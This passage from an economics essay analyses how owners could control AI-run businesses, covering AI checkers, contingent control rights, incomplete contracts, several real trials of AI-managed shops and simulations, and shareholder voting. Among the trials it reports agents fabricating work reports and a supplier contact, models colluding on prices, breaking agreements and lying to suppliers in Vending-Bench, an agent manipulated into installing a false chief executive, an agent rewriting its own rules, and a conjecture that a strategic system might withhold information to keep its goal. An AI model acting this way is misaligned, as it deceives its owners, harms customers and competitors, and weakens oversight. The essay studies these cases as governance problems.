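Owners could also use a second AI system to check the first. Suppose it catches 89% of the proposals that the owner would have rejected, the rate of Anthropic's classifier, and sends them back until she gets what she wanted. With the figures in the bottom row, her payoff rises from 30 to about 92 without any effort of her own. At the rate of the AI reviewer in Yan's experiment, which stopped about 54% of unrequested actions, it rises to about 68. A checker that only blocked proposals would leave her at 30, because in this version of the model an option she does not want is worth no more to her than doing nothing. Recognising a dangerous command is also easier than recognising a bakery that its owners would not have wanted, so a checker may catch a smaller share of unwanted business proposals.

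The checker is another agent, with its own degree of congruence with the owner. If it came from the same supplier as the system it checks, it might share the same blind spots. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another agent, because developers have trained them to follow instructions and they tend to please. The OpenAI agents that worked together in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another, so an owner cannot assume that separate copies will act independently.

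An owner does not need an endless chain of checkers, each checking the one before. Even if she could not examine a million decisions, she could test one checker by planting orders she knew to be wrong and measuring the share it caught. This is far less work and gives her a number she can act on, though it covers only the kinds of fault she thought to plant.

She could also set systems against each other. Park cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on advocates, who each present a selective case but keep one another in check because the losing side can appeal. One system might argue for closing a branch and another for keeping it, and the family would judge the arguments. This would make cases easier to examine, so the family would decide more of them itself. In a 2000 working paper, Dessein describes a role for intermediaries, who take over the decision and so limit the loss of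 control while preserving enough communication. A checker with the power to decide would be such an intermediary, and its aims would matter as much as those of the system below it.

### Taking control in stated conditions

An owner might leave every decision to the system until something specific goes wrong. In one version, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent needs no prior approval, but the owner can review what it has started and stop it at some loss to herself. Suppose that stopping the system lowers her payoff by 40, and that getting her own way raises it by 100 in some matters and 10 in others. She will stop the system in the large matters and accept its decisions in the small ones. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeaching a president, or to a takeover that removes a company's managers.

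In Aghion and Bolton's 1992 model, the contract gives the founder control while a measure that both sides can verify is good, and gives the investor control when it is bad. The venture capital contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg studied work this way. Investors can use them without following the founder's daily decisions, but they need a reliable measure, a court that will enforce the transfer of control and someone to replace the founder.

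Owners of an automated firm could write similar conditions for its AI system, then ignore most decisions and give a few their full attention. This answers much of the argument from overload, but the conditions would have to cover each of the owners' goals. Profit would be a poor trigger for the bakery family, because switching to cheap foreign grain would raise it. The family would need a separate test of the grain by a laboratory that did not rely on the system's ledger.

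The family would also need some way to run the bakeries once it had taken control. An investor who removes a founder can hire another manager to lead the existing staff, but nobody in the family's twelve shops would ever have ordered flour. The family could prepare by letting an older system run one branch for a week each year.

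## How an AI system fills the gaps in its owner's instructions

Even if the bakery family has chosen its system carefully, tested it, and decided when to take back control, the system will meet situations that nobody thought of when the family wrote its instructions. An oven may fail at four in the morning. A farmer may die, leaving heirs who will sell the whole harvest or none of it. A school may want 300 rolls a day, which one branch can supply only by turning away its regular customers. The family's instruction to bake on the premises from grain grown in the county doesn't settle what to do in any of these cases.

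Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that any goal people state for an AI system is an incomplete contract. In their example of an ordinary contract, a buyer orders 100 pounds of peas for $200, to arrive next Tuesday. Neither side expects the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the contract leaves out both exceptions. For AI, they give the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race.

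Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI goals have gaps for the same kinds of reasons that contracts do: designers do not foresee some side effects, judge some of the engineering too costly, and want some goals that no known training method can instil. Some gaps are deliberate. Two companies may sign a vague contract and plan to renegotiate once they know more, and a designer may release a system and plan to correct its goal later, at the risk of some harm in the meantime. More careful drafting would reduce the gaps but not eliminate them.

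### Who may fill a gap, and who does

The owner keeps the right to fill gaps in the instructions, which is a residual control right, but the system is what fills them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent puts a proposal to the owner, whereas an AI system may fill a gap without proposing anything. If each of the twelve branches meets 100 questions a day that the instructions leave open, the system will answer 36,000 of them in a 30-day month. The family can change the answers for the next month, but not for bread already sold. It may also never learn that a question came up, because the system may not have treated it as one.

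The family could tell the system to ask whenever its instructions do not settle a matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced system's readiness to ask might be evidence about its aims, because a system loses more from an owner's intervention when its aims are further from the owner's. They add that the number of questions would prove little. A system could ask only about matters where it expected agreement and decide the rest itself, so the family would also need to know what it had not asked about.

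### What people fill gaps from

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only the boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but she understands that it implicitly forbids breaking them. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. She also knows that some terms cannot be read into the contract, such as a duty to finish the job after her employer has locked her out. If she and her employer disagreed about what the contract implied, a court could decide, and both can roughly predict its decision.

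A fixed rule about vases would not replace this judgement. The boxes might contain medical equipment for injured patients, and then nobody would care if the vase broke. Or the patients might believe that breaking the vase would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that AI systems learn to predict what the people around them would condemn, and treat that condemnation as a loss. They offer this as a conjecture and do not claim to know how to build such systems.

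A robot that knows nothing about vases may knock one over while carrying out its owner's instructions. A present-day language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can explain why people walk around vases, but it can know a norm and still give it little weight. The owner cannot dock its pay or warn other employers about it, as they could with a human worker. Whether a robot run by such a model goes around the vase depends on what the model's training has made it inclined to do, including the limits its maker has set, and on what the owner's stated goal rewards.

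A stated goal can do damage when only part of what the owner wants is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better, even though scores are easy to measure. By the same reasoning, a family that wants both profit and good bread might do better to set a modest profit target than to ask for as much profit as possible, because the system can meet a modest target without changing the recipe.

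### Project Vend

The best-documented trial of an AI system running a business took place in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company set up a small shop with Andon Labs, which tests AI models, and put a version of Claude named Claudius in charge. The two companies were in effect the owners. Anthropic's staff were the customers, and Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves.

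In the first phase, which lasted about a month in the spring of 2025, the shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, an office messaging service. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told Claudius to generate profits. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

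Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, because an agent who keeps the whole return gets the full benefit of running it well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to AI design as rewarding a system for the results of the whole business, not only for its own narrow task. A system that tags photographs on a social network might also lose reward when its mistakes cause bad publicity. Anthropic and Andon Labs called Claudius the owner but did not train it on the shop's results.

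Claudius lost nearly 20% of the shop's value, according to Ground News' *Here’s What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. Someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some goods away. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Anthropic reported that Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to the codes, but was offering them again within days.

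The owners found out about most of this almost at once because their own staff were getting the discounts. On 31 March, Claudius described a restocking conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no such person, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It went back to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what set it off. The owners could easily catch the first invention because Sarah was supposed to work for one of them. If the bakery's system invented a contact at a flour mill, the family would have to ring the mill to find out.

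For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including records of its customers and what it had paid for each item. Claudius still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic.

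Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of Cash. The overseers sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, which an owner might fear when an agent and its checker come from the same supplier.

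One episode from this phase shows a gap that the owners filled themselves. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. Cash cancelled after a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts in onions. The instructions had not mentioned this law, and a human shopkeeper might not have heard of it either. The owners avoided the contract because someone who knew the law happened to read the conversation.

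The other gap concerned who could give Claudius orders. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department backed "Big Dawg", then proposed "Big Mihir" instead, after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the post. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and return it to Cash. Their formal authority was enough because they also controlled the system and saw what had happened. If an AI system accepts a stranger's claim to be in charge, the owner can lose control of the firm while keeping legal title.

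### A shop and a café

Andon Labs went on to open real businesses that serve the public. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying Luna could "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna designed the shop and chose to sell art prints, books, candles and food. It also hires the staff, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while people greet customers and fill shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

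An owner who gives an AI system money, premises and the words "make a profit" has left nearly everything about the business open, including what sort of shop it should be. The owners of the shop run by the AI agent Luna did not mind. Axel Backlund, one of the two founders, says in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they want to understand how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common. Luna's goal was profit, but the owners' goal was research, so the shop could serve their purpose even if it lost money, as long as they learned from it.

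KTVU reported that Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders in the shop's first two weeks. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and prints a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Luna owned the shop in name only, since Andon Labs had signed the lease and supplied the money, but a customer or supplier could not have told from the site who was responsible for the shop.

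In mid-April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. By May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*. Much of the money had gone on setup, so these figures do not show whether the café could cover its running costs. Mona also accepted a loss on one event for publicity, according to Distill Intelligence, a company news site. Human managers do this too, but the goal of making a profit does not specify how much to lose now to gain customers later, and an owner may want a say in that decision.

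Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays some of the purchases made by the AI, Mona. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes going off, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its stranger orders to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

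Visitors to the café could therefore learn what was going wrong, but a fully automated café would have nobody to build the shelf. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Karakaya, a critic from outside the company, warns that such a system's mistakes can harm people as well as the business if there is no organisation around it to catch them. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has added protections for the people its agents employ. Here, too, the owners set limits themselves instead of leaving them to the system.

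### Reports of work that nobody did

The journalist Evan Ratliff started a company, HurumoAI, whose other co-founders and employees were all AI agents. He told them to build a product involving AI agents and let them run the company from day to day. In *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* (Feltman), Ratliff gives the results after just under a year. The agents had built an app that watches videos for people tempted to procrastinate and sends them a summary. It had a fair number of users, but the company had made no money and raised none from investors.

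Ratliff's main difficulty was finding out what his agents had done. They would phone him unprompted to report a day's work that they had made up. He came to assume that about 10% of what they told him was invented, and he had to work out which parts. If a report contains ten items, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is false. The agents also struggled to supervise the one human intern they hired, because they forgot what they had asked her to do.

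Ratliff could still choose the company's direction, and he got the kind of product he had asked for. The AI system filled some of the gaps in ways he would not have chosen, such as naming the app Sloth Surf, which he doesn't much like. His case is harder to dismiss than the eggs, because a false report makes it harder for the owner to discover every other fault. Newer models may invent less, but a system that fabricated only one item in a thousand could be more dangerous if its owner had stopped checking, which Ratliff could never do.

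### Buying a company for an AI to run

In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced that it would spend up to $1 million on an existing company to test an AI chief executive, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, the goal was to double revenue within six months, and people would keep only legal duties such as signing documents, arranging bank accounts and filing taxes.

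By 9 November, Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and put its system, Steve, in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. These are the company's own figures, and it has a product to promote. They also measure revenue, which a business can double by selling below cost or spending heavily on advertising. Nothing suggests that Steve did either, but an owner who cared about profit would need a different measure.

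People have a larger role than in the July plan. A human owner sets the direction and makes what Skyfall AI calls "business-critical" decisions. Whoever determines which decisions are critical has a lot of influence, since a system that buys dough every day might not classify frozen dough as critical.

Stanciuc describes a gap in Steve's own rules. One of its agents assigned a website update to another, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually rewrote its rules, and a coordinating agent now settles such disagreements. That agent has a small residual control right, of the kind Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expected AI agents to need. The repair was sensible, but the system had changed who decides what inside the firm. An owner who wants to stay able to set the goals would need to see each such change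 and be able to reverse it.

### Price-fixing in a simulation

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business for comparing models. In the second version, each model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the model.

In a round of simulated vending competition that Andon Labs published in late July 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices once they learned they were rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus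 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, more than either rival, and lied to suppliers. Distill Intelligence notes that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

A model that aimed only for the highest balance might lie to its competitors because doing so can raise its profits. Suppose three machines sell 300 drinks a day between them, each drink costs $1 to supply, and customers buy from the cheapest machine or spread themselves evenly if prices are equal. If all three charge $2, each machine earns $100 a day. A model that has persuaded the others to charge $2 can drop its own price to $1.90, sell all 300 drinks and earn $270. It can keep profiting this way for as long as the others believe its promises.

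Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, and a human manager would normally take "make as much money as you can" to exclude it. But many human managers have joined cartels, often without telling their firms' owners, so the models' conduct is not unusual by business standards. It is also harder to interpret than conduct in a real shop, because no customer overpaid and a model might treat a simulation as a game that involves bluffing. Anthropic warns that simulations like this one are only a limited guide to how agents will behave in the real world.

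### Telling a mistake from a badly stated goal

Mona's egg order was a mistake that a more competent system would not have made, because it served neither the stated goal nor anything else the owners wanted. The cartels did serve the stated goal, but that goal lacked terms that any decent owner would have wanted in it. A more competent system given the same goal might fix prices more skilfully and leave less evidence in its emails. Better models, tools and procedures reduce mistakes like Mona's, as the second phase of Project Vend showed, but only the owner, or someone acting for the owner, can correct the goal.

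In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 had the highest balance and broke the most agreements, but Claude Fable 5 performed poorly and still formed cartels. The results therefore do not prove that greater competence brings more deceit.

Claudius's discounts had a different cause. The owners had asked for profit clearly enough, and Claudius understood the case against the discounts when someone explained it. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius filled the gaps in its instructions with an aim that its owners had not chosen for the shop, although one of them, Anthropic, had trained the model. Firmer instructions helped. Poor memory may also explain part of the problem, since Claudius forgot other lessons too.

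An owner who sees only the accounts could easily mistake the cause of a profit or loss. A loss might come from a system that buys too many eggs or from one that is kind to customers, and a record profit might come from good management or from a cartel. To find the cause, the owner would have to look at particular decisions and ask what the system would have done with the same information and a different instruction.

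### Which conditions held

| Trial | Conduct followed the owners' choice | Owners could tell | Owners could choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | No: they asked for profit and got a loss | Yes, within hours or days | Yes |
| Project Vend, second phase | Mostly, with costly exceptions | Yes, often because a colleague spoke up | Yes, though they had to remove a false chief executive |
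| Andon Labs' shop and café | Profit not yet in the first weeks; the research aim, yes | Yes, through staff and visitors | Yes, within the terms of the lease |
| HurumoAI | Partly: the agents built the product | Only by checking every report | Yes |
| Skyfall AI | Revenue has grown in one business of three | Probably, for the decisions that reach the owner | Yes, as Skyfall describes it |
| Vending-Bench | Yes, to the letter | Yes, because researchers could read the emails | Yes, between runs |

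Few of these trials tested whether a different choice would have changed the firm's conduct. None of the real businesses was compared with an otherwise identical one that had a different goal. The second phase of Project Vend comes closest, because the owners changed their instructions and saw prices, waiting times and discounts change as a result. This is evidence that owners can steer how a shop operates, but weaker evidence on whether they could make it serve some end other than profit, such as keeping county farmers in business.

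The middle column probably makes automation look better than it is, because the owners were researchers, journalists and founders who had set up these businesses to watch them. In Anthropic's case they sat a few steps from the fridge, whereas few shareholders would even read their firm's messages every day. The first column may be too harsh in places, since Anthropic's staff were trying to trick Claudius for fun. But Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters also quickly manipulated it when Anthropic let them try, and real fraudsters would have a stronger motive than either group.

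The last column is the least tested. The owners could change their minds because they held the passwords, the businesses were tiny, and closing them would have done little harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a more strategic system might act to keep its original goal, for instance by withholding information from an owner who was considering a change. A few months of running a lunchroom fridge were unlikely to reveal that. Andon Market's three-year lease would allow a longer trial, which would be especially informative if its owners lost interest and stopped monitoring it.

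## Shareholder voting as a way of choosing a firm's goals

The owners in these trials could change a shop's goal by messaging its agent. In a company with thousands of shareholders, no single one can do that. The shareholders first have to decide as a group what they want, mainly by voting.

### What shareholders can and cannot decide

Shareholders of listed companies usually vote on directors every year. American shareholders also vote on mergers, executive pay and changes to the charter (the company's founding document). The board makes the other big decisions, so in an automated firm it would choose the AI system and write its instructions, unless the charter reserved those decisions for shareholders.

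A shareholder vote on a merger binds the company. According to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), shareholders blocked the sale of Core Scientific, a data-centre company, to CoreWeave in 2025. In January 2026 STAAR Surgical, which makes lenses for the eye, failed to win enough votes for its sale to Alcon, even after postponing the meeting several times. An investor with 27.5% of STAAR had opposed the price and the way the board reached it.

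Most shareholder proposals are only recommendations. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) cites a finding that American boards carried out 31.1% of the proposals that passed and 3.2% of those that failed. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for shareholder proposals averaged 27.9% in 2026 and that no environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026. All the proposals that passed in the first half of 2026 concerned governance, such as electing every director each year, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026). Votes on executive pay are also advisory. They received average support of 91.4%, and 0.9% of pay plans were voted down, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026).

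Suppose the bakery chain were a listed company and a shareholder proposed that it bake every loaf on the premises from county grain. Judging by this record, the proposal would probably fail, and the board could ignore it even if it passed. Shareholders who cared enough would do better to elect directors who favoured county grain.

### What an informed vote is worth

Cuñat and colleagues estimate that adopting one governance proposal raises a company's value by 2.8%, or about $600 million for the average company in their sample. A shareholder with $10,000 of shares would gain $280. If the chance that her vote decides the matter is one in a million, informing herself is worth about three hundredths of a cent to her, and reading the voting papers might take an hour. She gets the $280 anyway if other shareholders read them and vote well.

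A fund with 5% of the company would gain $30 million. If its block decided one vote in ten, an informed vote would be worth $3 million on average, enough to pay for a good deal of research. But the gain belongs to the fund's investors. A manager who charges them 0.05% a year would collect an extra $15,000 a year on the full $30 million, so even a very large holder may spend little on deciding how to vote.

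*Proxy Voting Statistics & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports turnout for the first half of 2025. Retail investors, individuals who hold shares directly, owned 29% of shares and voted 28% of them. Institutions owned 71% and voted 76.6%. Retail investors therefore cast only about 13% of the votes. An AI assistant that read the papers for a few cents would remove most of the cost, but that is still a hundred times what the informed vote was worth to the holder in the example. People who vote must have other reasons, such as a sense of duty or a cause they care about.

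### Two accounts of how owners lost control

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the result of such indifference in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance and judged that managers controlled 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth. No shareholder in these companies had a big enough stake to dominate. The largest holder in AT&T, the telephone company, owned less than 1%. Managers also ran the proxy system, by which shareholders who miss the meeting authorise someone else to vote for them, so a board could in effect pick its own successors. Shareholders had exchanged control for an income and a security they could easily sell, which made them nominal owners in the terms used here.

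John Kenneth Galbraith's explanation, in *The New Industrial State* (1967), was that power goes to whoever supplies the factor of production that is hardest to obtain. He thought this was once land, then capital, and by the 1960s the organised knowledge of specialists. Designing a car takes engineers, metallurgists and market researchers, each of whom has part of the necessary knowledge. A chief executive who overrules their joint decision risks undoing something she doesn't understand. Galbraith called these specialists the "technostructure" and thought they sought first security, including enough profit to keep shareholders quiet, and then growth.

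If Berle and Means were right that owners lose control because they are scattered, one person with most of the votes would keep control of an automated firm. If Galbraith was right, an AI system that held all the specialised knowledge would take over the technostructure's power, and even a sole owner would find the system hard to resist.

Neither account fits every company. Rafael La Porta and colleagues (1999) found that large companies in most wealthy countries had a controlling shareholder, often a family or the state. In the 1980s, American managers lost their jobs when outsiders bought their companies, despite having the specialised knowledge Galbraith described.

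### Remedies for absent owners, and whether they would work on AI

In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys shares directly from shareholders against the managers' wishes, then replaces the board. Say a company is worth $100 million as its managers run it and would be worth $150 million under better ones. A bidder can offer $125 million and still profit. Small shareholders only have to compare the offer with the current share price. Managers responded with "poison pills", which let the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a bidder's stake passes a limit, and with staggered boards, where only some of the directors face election each year.

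Takeovers work partly because managers fear losing their jobs. An AI system with no stake in keeping its position would not have that fear, but a bidder could still replace it, perhaps more easily than a whole management team. The bidder would need the right to do so, and the system's supplier may be able to cancel its contract when the firm changes hands, as OpenAI tried to do with Cursor. If the system did care about staying in place, it might recommend a poison pill to the board, as threatened managers did.

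Share-based pay is harder to carry over to AI systems. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy (1990) calculated that American chief executives gained only $3.25 for every $1,000 they added to shareholders' wealth, and companies later paid them far more in shares and options. An AI system has nothing to spend the money on. Developers could train it on the share price instead, but that would give it a single measurable target, with all the risks of a badly stated goal. Pay would still influence the people who instruct the system. If they hold shares, they will want the price to rise, even if other shareholders have other goals too.

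Activist funds buy a stake, often around 5%, and campaign for a change of strategy or new directors. They rarely need a shareholder vote. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counts 98 campaigns that ended in 2026, of which six went to a vote. Activists gained 58 board seats, 57 by settlement. Like the power company's right to dismiss the mine manager, the right to vote changes the bargain even when it isn't used. Activist campaigns seem the remedy most likely to keep working in automated firms, because they put pressure on directors, and human directors would still mind losing their seats. The funds might have more trouble finding out what was wrong, since an automated firm would have few former employees to ask.

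Index funds hold every company in a market index, so they can't sell the badly run ones. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 biggest listed companies. Their large holdings reverse the dispersed ownership that Berle and Means described, but each manager votes at thousands of companies and has little to gain from studying any one of them. A simple rule for all companies would suit them better, such as voting against the directors of any automated firm that had no independent audit of its AI system.

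### Whether votes change what companies do

Better-run companies may adopt better rules, so comparing companies with and without those rules cannot show that the rules helped. Cuñat and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A company where 50.1% voted in favour should on average resemble one where 49.9% did, except that its proposal passed. They used 3,984 shareholder proposals on governance from 1997 to 2007.

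On the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed gained 1.3% more than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. After a week the difference was 2.4%. Passing a proposal to remove a takeover defence reduced the number of defences by an average of about 0.3 within two years and 0.5 within four, so boards often acted on votes that did not bind them. The 2.8% estimate of the value of adopting a proposal comes from dividing the market's reaction by the increase in the chance that the board would act, allowing for later proposals.

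Companies that lost a takeover defence made fewer acquisitions in later years, though the fall was statistically significant only in the third year, and their capital spending grew more slowly. This suggests that the higher share price did not reflect only investors' expectations of a takeover bid. Managers seem to have stopped some of the expansion that had benefited them more than shareholders.

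Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger (2019) raised a serious objection to the design. They found that management won far more of the close votes than would be expected by chance, which suggests that boards can sway a result they expect to be tight. Companies with votes just above 50% may therefore differ from those with votes just below it. Cuñat and colleagues had found no such difference across a long list of company characteristics, but that list would not capture a board's skill at gathering votes.

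Most of the votes in this study also gave shareholders more power over managers without setting the company's goals. Shareholders passed 53% of the proposals against takeover defences and 4.2% of those on pay. The gain on the day was 2.1% for proposals from institutions and not statistically different from zero for proposals from individuals.

Human managers' pride and ambition may explain part of the effect. In another paper, Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe apply the same method to proposals that shareholders should vote regularly on executive pay. Adopting such a vote raised market value by about 4% and improved profits and productivity but barely changed pay. They interpret the pay vote as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive. An AI system might carry on as before after a vote of 55%, unless the directors responded by changing its instructions.

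Jan Fichtner and colleagues (2017) found that the three largest index fund managers sided with company management in more than 90% of votes. That could mean deference, or that companies had already settled the disputed points in private. In 2017 the three began a campaign to get more women onto boards, threatening to vote against directors. Todd Gormley and colleagues (2023) found that companies where the three held larger stakes responded more. They estimate that the campaign led American companies to add at least two and a half times as many women to their boards in 2019 as in 2016. In this case large shareholders chose a goal and companies acted on it, but the fund managers chose it without asking their investors, and all three dropped their numerical targets in 2025.

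### Selling shares or using them

A shareholder who dislikes what a company does can sell their shares. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, note that 38% of Americans were boycotting at least one company, and that some investors now boycott shares in the same way. In the full version of the paper, *Exit versus Voice* (2022), they examine whether leaving in this way ("exit") does more good than staying and voting ("voice").

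In one model, companies can harm outsiders, and some investors care about that harm. If most investors are even slightly socially responsible, shareholder voting produces the best outcome for society. Exit, meaning divestment or boycott, does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit is more effective than voting, but neither generally produces the best outcome.

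A shareholder needs to care only slightly about other people to vote for a change that benefits them, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a company has a million equal shareholders, and a cleaner process would cost it $10 million while sparing its neighbours $15 million of harm. The change costs each shareholder $10 and leaves everyone else, taken together, about $5 million better off. If a shareholder values other people's gains at 1% of her own and her vote decides the matter, she weighs $10 against $50,000 and votes for the change. She would still do so if she valued their gains at 0.001% of her own.

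Selling takes far more goodwill than voting. Even on the generous assumption that the company improves in proportion to the number of shareholders who sell, her sale does $5 of good, which she values at five cents. If selling costs her $2 in fees and a less diversified portfolio, she will sell only if she gives others a weight above 40%. Investors who don't care about the neighbours will also buy the shares at a slight discount, which undoes some of the effect.

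The voting result depends on shareholders knowing about the $15 million of harm, on someone putting the question to a vote, and on the company carrying out the result. In practice, few small shareholders inform themselves, and boards carry out fewer than a third of the proposals that pass. Automation might improve compliance if a binding vote changed the system's instructions directly. Automation could do little for the neighbours if most shareholders were selfish, because the neighbours have no votes.

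### Handing the vote to software

For decades, large investors saved themselves work by following the voting recommendations of two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. The advisers' influence is falling. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026) measures it as the gap in support between pay plans that an adviser backed and those it opposed. Among America's 3,000 largest listed companies, the gap fell from 27.7 percentage points in 2021 to 19.8 in 2026. The gap overstates the advisers' influence if investors dislike the same plans for their own reasons.

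Politics has contributed to the decline of proxy advisers. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes an antitrust investigation that American regulators opened in November 2025 and a presidential order against the advisers the following month. AI has also given large investors an alternative. JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, told staff in January 2026 that it would stop using outside advisers for American votes and use its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, instead, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the platform would manage the voting, analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and send recommendations to portfolio managers. People therefore still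 have the final say at JPMorgan, though the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that they may not use it often.

The advisers are turning to AI too. Glass Lewis decided in 2025 to end its standard recommendations (ThinkAdvisor, 2025), and in September 2026 it merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company (Dina, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*, 2026). An official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, called AI-assisted recommendations a "near-term reality" (Mondaq, *SEC And Large Banks Continue Pushback On Proxy Advisers After JPMorgan*, 2026). The SEC still holds investment firms responsible for how they vote, but its December 2026 guidance lets them abstain or copy the proportions in which other shareholders voted (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026).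 Copying gives more weight to the shareholders who decided for themselves.

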